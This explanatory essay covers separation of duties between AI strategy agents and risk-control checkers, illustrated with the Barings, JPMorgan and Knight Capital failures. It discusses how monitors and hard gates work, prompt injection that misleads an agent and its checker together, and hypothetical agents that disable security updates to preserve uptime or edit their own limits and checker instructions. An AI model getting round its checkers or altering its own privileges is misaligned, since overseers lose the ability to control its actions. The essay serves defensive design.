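# Separation of duties between risk-control and strategy agents in AI-run systems

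## What separation of duties is and what it needs to work

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single person or agent can both propose an action and approve it. Banks apply it to payments. One clerk enters the amount, account number and date of a payment to a supplier, and a second clerk compares the entry with the invoice before releasing the money. The first clerk cannot release it. Bankers call this rule maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. A dishonest clerk therefore needs an accomplice, and the second clerk can catch typing errors. Barings, a London bank, lacked this protection before it collapsed in 1995, because one trader controlled both the trading and the records of it.

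A company can build the same arrangement with AI agents. Suppose a purchasing agent reads the stock levels, picks a supplier and drafts a payment. A second agent looks up the invoice and the supplier's bank details for itself, then releases or refuses the payment. The purchasing agent has no bank credentials, so it can't move money on its own.

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to interpret its surroundings, make decisions and take actions. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK use the term in roughly this sense in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, and the agent adds tools, memory and permission to operate other software. A strategy agent chooses or carries out actions to pursue a goal such as profit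 or a finished task. A risk-control agent, or checker, is a separate agent, program or human whose job is to check, limit, veto or halt the strategy agent.

The six agencies caution that governance rules designed for people do not always carry over to AI agents. Separation of duties is a good example, because two AI agents may be copies of one model reading the same document, whereas two clerks have different memories and training.

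### What a checker can do

A checker may hold any of four powers. It can monitor, which means reading the strategy agent's actions and raising an alarm. It can limit those actions by setting bounds in advance, such as a ceiling on each payment, a list of approved suppliers, or a maximum number of orders per hour. It can veto a proposed action before it takes effect. It can also halt the agent's activity altogether, a power that trading law calls a kill switch or kill functionality. Monitoring is the weakest of the four because a monitor can flag a bad payment but depends on somebody else to stop it.

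It also matters when a control acts. A veto or a limit works before an action is taken, and surveillance checks actions afterward. A halt prevents the next action but doesn't undo earlier ones. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office tells federal managers to prioritize preventive controls.

Surveillance is still useful where an action is easy to undo or where advance checks would be too slow, but it depends heavily on a reliable record. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), compared surveillance to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. They added that computer systems rarely rely on this method because a clever attacker can repair the damage and alter the record of it.

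A checker can also be as simple as a hard gate, which is a fixed rule in ordinary code that rejects an action whatever the language model outputs. For example, a gate might refuse every payment above $10,000. It would still pass a $9,900 payment to a fraudster, because the rule checks only the amount. A language model used as the checker might detect that the recipient's bank account is only a week old, but a cleverly worded message might also mislead it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using both kinds of checker in overlapping layers.

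### How the rule entered computing

Saltzer and Schroeder called their version of the rule separation of privilege. They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because an organisation can give the keys to different holders so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the lock. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes, nuclear weapons that fire only if two different people both give the correct command, and computer systems that let users add new types of protected data, which usually depend on the principle. They wrote that the keyholders can be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so a pair of software agents fits the principle as they stated it. But two agents that both accept the same forged invoice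 don't meet its standard, even if each holds its own key, because a single deception was enough to fool both.

Requiring a second approval also does little good if an agent can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore called for complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and they told designers to be sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a scenario in which an AI system takes such a shortcut. A customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions from start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent then runs account-management functions that should have needed a fresh check for each request.

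Saltzer and Schroeder focused on who may access information. Companies often worry more about whether their records are correct, and in 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a model to address this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Users may change important records only by running approved programs, and each program must take the records from one valid state to another. A transfer must debit one account and credit another by the same amount. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which records, and the list must respect separation of duty. Whoever certifies a program may not run it, and only the certifier may change the list of people who can. Every program must also log enough to reconstruct what happened.

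The paper soon led two professional societies and two US government bodies to sponsor a meeting in Massachusetts in October 1987, which is covered in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. For AI systems, the useful addition is the separation between writing the rules and working under them, because an agent that can edit its own list of permitted actions is not really limited by it.

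The rule applies to each transaction and need not tie a person to one role. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not do both for the same voucher. If an AI agent that makes purchases and one that releases payments are copies of the same model, it is unclear whether they count as one clerk or two, and the older rules never had to settle this.

The current version for US federal systems is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as SP 800-53. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. NIST explains in its commentary that the control is meant to address abuse of authorised privileges and reduce the risk of malicious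 activity "without collusion". NIST also specifies that security staff who administer access controls should not administer the audit functions as well.

Dual authorisation, another control in the same catalogue, is closer to maker-checker because two authorised individuals must approve a command before it runs. NIST suggests rotating this duty to make collusion harder, and tells organisations to consider the risk of delay when protecting public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

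Under AC-5, each organisation decides which duties to separate, and the commentary is written for individuals and roles. NIST is developing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The planned overlays include one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, but the only outline on the page so far is for predictive AI.

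In their published advice on AI agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners tell developers to codify separation of duties by giving agents distinct roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. They recommend requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a human as well for high-stakes ones. They also recommend that a secondary agent validate new tasks against policy before those tasks run, but give no figures for how often it would catch a bad task. They advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work.

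### Four tests of independence

A firm can assign the roles correctly and still get very little from its checkers. Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest and keep about $894 million of principal inside the bank, but it sent the principal to 315 lender accounts as well. A maker, a checker and an approver had all taken part in what the bank called a six-eye process. According to BTW Media, all three believed that selecting one field in the payment software would direct the principal to an internal account, but the operating instructions required three. The final on-screen warning showed neither the total nor that principal would leave the bank.

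The software's design made the mistake easier. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, a law firm's account of the case, explains that the program released every payment externally unless somebody overrode that default. Saltzer and Schroeder had recommended refusing by default, because a mistake then tends to block something harmless and people notice it quickly. Citibank's error came to light the next day, but the bank did not win its appeal until September 2022 (*2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*, 2022).

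Citibank had separated the duties. The three people who handled the payment lacked independence from one another in their beliefs about the software. Four tests cover the main ways in which a checker can lack independence:

- The strategy agent cannot overrule or disable the checker.
- The checker has evidence that the strategy agent did not write.
- The checker gains no reward from the strategy agent's success.
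- The checker does not make the same mistakes as the strategy agent.

Citibank's process clearly failed the test on mistakes. It arguably failed on evidence too, because the final warning left out the facts that would have exposed the error.

An agent that cannot turn off its checker may still be able to get around it by editing the checker's instructions, raising its own spending cap, or labeling a payment as routine so that it never reaches review. ASD's ACSC and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges, and want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Saltzer and Schroeder described a hardware version of the same precaution. A register in the processor fixes which part of memory a program may use, and only a supervisor program can change the register. If any program could change it, a misbehaving program could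 rewrite its own memory bounds.

Independent evidence is easy to neglect because the strategy agent's own account is the easiest thing to read. If a second clerk takes the account number from the first clerk's entry, the check can't show whether the number is correct. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker gets in through a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because each action ran under the trusted agent's identity. The agencies therefore want agents to have no write access to logs, and several independent monitoring systems to compare the agents' reports with the system's own records.

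The test on reward has no counterpart in AC-5, which deals with permissions. For a human checker, the usual problem is pay. A risk officer whose bonus rises with trading profit has a reason to approve the trade. An AI checker can have a similar problem because of its training or instructions. The six agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates to avoid reboots. A checker with the same goal would have no reason to refuse. A checker rewarded only for blocking could make the opposite error, because it can score perfectly by blocking everything.

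Mistakes are the hardest of the four to test for. Correlated error is the tendency of two agents to be wrong about the same cases, and researchers have measured it between language models. It can come from shared training or from shared material. For example, one email containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, could mislead a strategy agent and its checker in the same way. NIST defines independence in a control on filters that screen data passing between security domains. Independent filters use different code bases and supporting libraries, such as image libraries from two vendors, and several independent system processes. Two agents running on the same language model would not meet that standard, however different their instructions. Two models from different companies are harder to judge because both may have learned from much the same text.

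### What a second check is worth

The value of a checker depends on a short formula:

chance of harm = chance the proposer errs × chance the checker misses, given that error

A miss is a harmful action that the checker lets through. The condition "given that error" matters because the checker faces only the errors that this proposer makes. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Suppose 2% of a strategy agent's proposals are harmful and the checker misses 10% of those. Then 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, so 0.2% of all proposals are harmful and get through, a tenth of the rate with no checker. If weaknesses shared by the two agents raise the miss rate to 60%, the figure becomes 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2%, and the checker stops only two-fifths of harmful proposals. Partial overlap between the agents' weaknesses is enough to cause this. If the checker misses every harmful proposal that falls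 within a shared weakness and 10% of the others, the miss rate reaches 60% when shared weaknesses cover five in nine harmful proposals.

A checker that catches 90% of the bad payments in a standard test set may therefore catch far fewer of those from the strategy agent it checks. The test should measure how often the checker misses that agent's actual errors.

The same reasoning applies to a longer chain of approvals. If 2% of proposals are harmful, and a checker and an approver each independently miss 10% of those, only 0.02% of all proposals get through both and do harm. If the approver misses exactly the same proposals as the checker, 0.2% still get through and the approver only adds delay.

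The formula also holds only if every proposal reaches the checker, a condition Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. If one harmful action in ten bypasses the checker, and the checker misses 10% of the rest, the share of harmful actions that get through is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. The chance of harm nearly doubles, from 0.2% to 0.38%.

Vetoes have a cost of their own. A false block is a harmless action that the checker refuses. Take 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful, and a checker that falsely blocks 2% of the harmless ones:

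| Outcome | Checker misses 10% | Checker misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals it vetoes | 18 | 8 |
| Harmful proposals it lets through | 2 | 12 |
| Harmless proposals it vetoes | about 20 | about 20 |
| Harmless proposals it lets through | about 960 | about 960 |

Even the better checker is wrong in slightly more than half of its vetoes. The worse checker issues fewer vetoes, about 28 compared with 38, so an operator who watched only that total might conclude that the strategy agent had improved.

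Leaving aside the cost of running the checker, the exchange is worthwhile if its 18 right vetoes save more than its 20 wrong ones lose. This requires a harmful action to cost more than about 1.1 times as much as a false block, or about 2.5 times if the miss rate is 60%. A payment to a fraudster easily exceeds either threshold, because wrongly blocking a legitimate payment usually only delays it. The case is less clear for trades, since the opportunity may be gone by the time anyone reverses the veto.

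When harmful proposals are rarer, a larger share of vetoes are wrong. With 2 harmful proposals in 1,000 instead of 20, the better checker makes about 2 correct vetoes and still about 20 wrong ones. A human who reviewed all 1,000 would read about 500 requests for each one that deserved refusal. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests that were safe to approve, raises the miss rate just as shared weaknesses do.

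## Barings and JPMorgan: bank controls that were missing or ignored

Banks usually split a trading business into a front office, which makes the trades, and a back office, which confirms each trade with the exchange or the other party, records it and settles the payment. This lets back-office staff see when the trades a trader reports differ from the exchange's records. Barings let one man run both offices in Singapore, and collapsed in 1995. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had its own risk staff, written limits and a separate group to review its models, but still lost $6.2 billion in 2012.

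### Barings: one man in charge of both offices

Nick Leeson became general manager and head trader of Barings Futures Singapore in 1992. Barings had authorised him to arbitrage futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. Futures on the Nikkei, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Osaka. When the two prices differed, he could buy on the cheaper exchange and sell on the more expensive one. His managers saw little risk in this because the positions offset each other. But for two and a half years he also took one-sided positions without authority, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry. By early 1995 he stood to profit only if the Nikkei rose without much volatility and Japanese bond prices fell.

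Leeson hid the losses from his unauthorised trades in account 88888, which an official report quoted by The Independent described as an errors account. Trading firms use such accounts for dealing mistakes they have yet to correct. He left the account out of his reports to London and entered false trades that made him look profitable, The Herald reported. His settlement clerks had standing instructions to shred the blue copy of the account's daily paperwork and give him the top one, according to an official report quoted by The Independent. A back-office manager who answered to somebody else would have seen that paperwork and could have asked whose positions it recorded.

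Leeson also needed cash for margin, the deposit a futures exchange demands against possible losses and increases as a position loses value. He reduced the margin he owed by netting the positions of a genuine arbitrage client, Baring Securities Japan, against opposite positions in account 88888, so the exchange's system calculated margin on the difference instead of the gross amount. According to The Independent, the figures should have come straight from the accounting system, but he arranged for them to arrive already netted.

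The rest of the money came mainly from London. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the House of Commons in July 1995 that Barings had sent it without independently checking the requests or trying to reconcile them with any known trading position (Hansard, 1995). Managers in London generally believed they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only about £31 million of client collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally considered the loans.

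The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. It reached £827 million by 27 February 1995, the day after Barings went into administration, and closing out the positions brought the total to £927 million. Barings had recorded capital of about £350 million, and the Reserve Bank of Australia noted that the bank might have survived if somebody had found the loss at the end of 1994. The Nikkei fell from mid-January, sharply at times, and about a quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day. The Reserve Bank concluded that supervisors could not expect statistical returns to warn them early of trading losses. Monthly or quarterly reporting is too slow for a position that can ruin a bank in weeks.

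Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office in August 1994 and recommended that Leeson, a trader, should no longer run the back office. According to Edwards (2004), they called his control of the front and back offices an excessive concentration of power and warned that he could override controls. Management replied that the practice would end immediately, but left him in charge of the back office. James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, did not accept that someone else should share the settlement work until around 6 February 1995, less than three weeks before the collapse.

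Even if Barings had promptly transferred settlements to a new manager, the check on Leeson might have been weak. Shale reported in *Euromoney* that Leeson had developed and installed the back-office system himself and had recruited the floor traders. A new settlements manager would have inherited his software and, at first, his way of doing things. For the change to work, Barings would have needed someone to compare the system's output directly with the exchange's statements.

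The Chancellor set up the official inquiry into Barings through the Board of Banking Supervision, a body attached to the Bank of England. The board's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) blamed unauthorised and concealed trading, serious failures of control and managerial confusion. It did not accept that the complexity of the business explained the loss, and concluded that individuals had failed to do their jobs. It told bank managers that clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system, and that they should deal quickly with weaknesses that internal auditors report.

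The board criticised the Bank of England less severely. In 1993 a Bank official informally excused Barings from the normal duty to give notice before an exposure exceeded 25% of capital. The Bank then took almost two years to reimpose the limit. The board called the concession an error of judgement and the delay unacceptable, but it could not establish whether the delay contributed to the collapse. Because Leeson declined to cooperate and legal obstacles prevented the board from obtaining some of the Singapore documents, it could not determine his motives or whether he acted alone. Its findings about the missing controls do not depend on either.

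The external auditors missed the problem too. Coopers & Lybrand's Singapore firm judged the controls there satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the lack of segregation of duties. The false information Leeson gave the firm is a better excuse for misjudging the size of the losses than for being wrong about who ran the back office, which anyone could have learned by asking.

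### JPMorgan: a new model for an old limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and its London staff also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely the market thinks companies are to default. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge against losses elsewhere. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of the portfolio's managers, the London Whale because his positions were so large. The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in March 2013. According to the subcommittee, the net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

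One of JPMorgan's main risk limits applied to value-at-risk (VaR), the bank's estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty. In mid-January 2012, the credit portfolio pushed the Chief Investment Office over its VaR limit and the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days running. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million rather than making the traders reduce their positions. According to the request for the increase, a new VaR model was on its way and would reduce the office's figure by 44%.

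When the office began using the new model at the end of January, its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the portfolio kept growing.

The analyst who had built the model worked for the traders. He ran it through a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data by hand from one to the next. JPMorgan's internal task force, which published its own report in January 2013, found an arithmetic error in it. To measure a change in a rate, the spreadsheet should have divided the difference between the new and old values by their average, but it divided by their sum:

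correct: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

used: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation divides the change by the average of the two rates, giving 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum, giving 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. This error halves every change, and the task force concluded that it had probably halved measured volatility and so lowered VaR. The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the trading office, had approved the model despite knowing about weaknesses in how it ran. The group set conditions, including automation of the manual steps, that the office had not met when the bank abandoned the model in May. The bank then returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

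VaR was one of several warnings. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012. The portfolio exceeded its limit on sensitivity to small changes in credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay) by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Staff complained that the measure was not sensible and discussed replacing it. A breach required people to notify one another but did not block the next trade. A hard gate would have blocked further purchases on the first day, although one that relied on the new VaR model would have opened again at the end of January.

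Another measure estimated an extreme one-year loss for the credit portfolio. At the start of March the estimate was $6.3 billion, and Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss came within about $100 million of the estimate. The match was partly luck, since the measure was meant to describe a very rare outcome and was not a forecast. But such a large figure deserved an investigation, and Weiland, whose job was to challenge the traders, sided with them in dismissing it.

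The task force learned from interviews that some risk managers in the office did not consider themselves independent enough of the business and did not feel empowered to ask hard questions or take their concerns to the bank's central risk staff. The office's risk committee met only three times in 2011, and nobody from outside the office regularly attended. The office had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012, when Irvin Goldman, who had little experience in risk management, took the post.

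The traders also influenced the valuations the controllers used. In early 2012 they stopped valuing positions near the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices and chose more favourable prices within that range. The office's valuation control staff accepted these prices because they fell inside the permitted range. The bank later reduced its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, told the traders to stop trading. The order came from the head of the business rather than the risk staff, and it left in place positions that were too large to sell quickly without moving the market against the bank. JPMorgan disclosed losses of about $2 billion on 10 May, and the total reached at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

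### How each bank fares on the four tests

The four tests of independence cover overruling, evidence, reward and shared mistakes. In Singapore, Leeson could overrule the settlement clerks who were supposed to check him because they took his orders. He could not overrule managers in London, who could have refused to send him money at any time. JPMorgan's traders could not abolish a limit, but their own analyst rewrote the model that measured them against it, and senior executives raised the limit in the meantime.

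Barings' London office relied on information that Leeson had written, although it also had better evidence. Inspectors for the Singapore government's inquiry found that Baring Securities received details of margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, according to the trade-press article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. Before the British report came out, the Singapore authorities were believed to think that senior managers had failed to act despite clear warning signs, according to The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers*. Barings' managers found account 88888 within hours of Leeson's disappearance, The Independent reported from the Singapore inquiry. At JPMorgan, the valuation staff started with the traders' prices, and their colleagues in risk management rejected a separate piece of evidence, the $6.3 billion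 estimate.

Barings clearly fails on reward. Its draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million after the bank had set aside the same amount for bonuses. Leeson's unrecognised losses that year were £185 million, so managers were sharing out profits that did not exist. Gordon Brown, the opposition's economic spokesman, told the Commons that senior executives' pay at Barings depended heavily on profits from derivatives. The case against JPMorgan on reward is weaker, because the findings on its risk managers concern their standing in the office more than their pay.

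Controls at both banks failed because staff shared the same mistaken beliefs. Barings' managers believed Leeson's account of a nearly riskless business, even though they acknowledged at one point that it was producing more than 60% of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue. Riskless trades do not normally earn that much, because competitors copy them. At JPMorgan, traders and risk staff had plenty of data but ignored the measures that gave the worst results, because both groups distrusted them.

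### Three lines, and the objection to them

Many banks now organise their controls using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in a 2013 position paper. Business managers form the first line and are responsible for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They set limits, and monitor and challenge the business. Internal auditors form the third line, report to the board and test whether the other two lines work.

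Barings had no working second line (risk control) in Singapore. Its third line (internal audit) did its job in August 1994, but the managers who received the audit did not act on it. JPMorgan formally had all three lines, but its second was weak because its members sat close to the traders and had too little authority over them.

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards argued in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that the three-lines model had given banks a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It said that responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had been diluted, and risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the front line. When three groups share responsibility for a risk, a trader can assume that the risk department will catch a problem while the risk department assumes that the trader has dealt with it. Barings shows how easily this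 can happen even without a formal model. Leeson reported through several management lines, and Clarke told the Commons that nobody accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994. Each extra reviewer can also slow a decision, which matters in a market where prices change by the second.

Defenders of the model reply that it describes roles and does not require three separate departments to approve every decision. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised the model in 2020, dropping "defence" from the name and allowing firms to blend first- and second-line roles, while keeping internal audit independent of management. A firm can agree limits in advance, so that ordinary trades go through at once and only a breach needs a second person. To address blurred responsibility, the Commission itself recommended assigning each important duty to a named individual, and UK law has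 done this for senior bankers since 2016.

The answer on accountability is convincing because it leaves one person to blame without removing the second check. The answer on speed carries a risk, because a second line that blends into the first can respond quickly, but its staff may not feel able to oppose the traders. This happened to the risk managers who worked beside the traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. Limits set in advance avoid most of the delay without that danger, provided the traders cannot change the limits or how the bank measures risk against them.

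### Effective challenge and the 2026 guidance

JPMorgan's reviewers failed to provide what US regulators called effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made this the central idea of their April 2011 guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7.

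Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the model's developers and when pay and culture reward criticism. Competence is the technical knowledge to find a fault, and influence is the authority and senior management backing to have it corrected. The guidance was already nine months old when JPMorgan adopted its new VaR model. The bank's Model Review Group was separate and had the skills to notice problems, but it lacked the influence to have them fixed before the Chief Investment Office used the model. The risk managers also lacked influence, and arguably incentives.

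Regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC announced the same change to the banks it supervises in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge but changes its conditions slightly. Challengers now need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. Incentives are no longer one of the three conditions, although the agencies mention misaligned incentives between developers and validators elsewhere as an example of a conflict of interest.

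The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes the agencies' new wording as a more flexible approach to organisational independence. The agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on how a bank arranges its risk function. JPMorgan's experience partly supports them, since a separate review group approved a faulty model. But the bank's risk managers said they stayed silent because they lacked independence from the business, so structure also mattered. A bank that reads the new wording as permission to put validators under the traders would repeat an important part of the 2012 failure.

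Several other passages address problems that the two cases exposed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. Where urgency prevents this, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about the model's limitations, and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. They also ask banks to consider the combined risk of all their models, including the risk that shared assumptions, data or methods can cause correlated errors. Internal auditors should judge whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective, but generally should not repeat the validation.

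The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance addresses AI mainly in a footnote. It excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other kinds of AI model. The agencies add that a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. They also exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. These boundaries would be awkward for a bank that let a language-model agent trade. The guidance would cover a conventional VaR model that supplied a number to a simple hard gate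 on the agent's order size, but not the gate or the agent.

The bank would still have to manage the agent's risk, but SR 26-2 would not include guidance on how to apply effective challenge to a system that produces a new argument for every trade. In April 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

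## Knight Capital and the legal duty to be able to stop an automated system

Trading regulators have gone further than the bank supervisors who wrote SR 26-2 by making some controls a legal duty. Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Since 2018, trading firms in the EU have also had to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Both sets of rules apply to automated orders whatever software produces them, so they would cover an AI agent that trades.

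Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to update one server. Unlike Nick Leeson at Barings, Knight's staff were not hiding anything and did not want the trades. The US rule was already in force, and Knight had concluded that it was complying with it.

### The server that kept the old code

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the events in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

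Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. A program called SMARS took each customer's order, known as the parent order, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme on 1 August for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The programmers also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched the function on. On a server with the new code, a "yes" would start the new function, but on a server with the old code it would start Power Peg.

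Power Peg was originally safe to run because it counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop when the parent order was full.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

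The first warnings were automatic emails that one of Knight's systems began sending at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. They named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them, so nobody acted.

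When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders, averaging about 1,500 trades a second.

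Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account within moments of when the market opened. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

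By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought a net total of about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net total of about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one. Because these effects reach other investors, regulators have a reason to require controls even if a broker is willing to risk its own money.

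### The checks that would have stopped it

The SEC identified several missing controls, and each would have acted at a different time:

| Check | When it could have acted | What Knight had instead |
|---|---|---|
| Retesting Power Peg after moving its counter | 2005 | No retest |
| A second technician reviewing the installation | Late July 2012 | No review and no written procedure |
| Treating the rejection emails as alerts | From 8:01 on 1 August | 97 emails that staff did not normally read |
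| Comparing orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | At the first excess order | Checks only on orders before they reached SMARS |
| A firm-wide limit that blocks new orders | When positions passed the limit | A screen that a person had to watch |

A review by a second technician, which is maker-checker applied to software, would have been the cheapest safeguard. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. The review would have worked only if the second technician had looked at the servers themselves. A reviewer who read only the first technician's list of completed servers might have approved it without noticing that one was missing.

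The most direct protection on the day would have been a hard gate between SMARS and the exchanges. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. The gate keeps its own count of the shares bought for that customer and rejects any child order that would take the total above 1,000. It works without any information about Power Peg, even if every server has the wrong code. Knight did have checks against mistaken orders, but it applied them before orders reached SMARS, and at that point the 212 parent orders looked normal. One price control did carry through to child orders, but it didn't apply to orders for the exchange's opening auction that Knight received before the opening, and all 212 were of that kind.

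A limit on total positions would have stopped the orders, but only after some bad trades had gone through. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second. At that rate, even a hypothetical limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

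Knight relied on a monitoring program called PMON, which displayed positions after trades took place. PMON did not send alerts or show the limits, so the person watching had to remember the limits. It also lagged during heavy trading, and some of its reports on 1 August were inaccurate. Knight had assigned a person to monitor positions, but that person had poor information and no automatic way to stop the orders.

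### Why Knight thought it had complied

Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the US rule took effect in July 2011. The department mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that PMON could not block an order.

A supervisory control group carried out later reviews in consultation with the trading and technology units, and a senior member of the business unit under review then had to approve the group's work. This approval step was a structural weakness because it reversed the usual separation of duties. A compliance analyst also looked over the reviews twice a year. The SEC did not blame the approval arrangement for the loss, but none of the reviews considered whether SMARS needed a control of its own.

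Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent prices based on it when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

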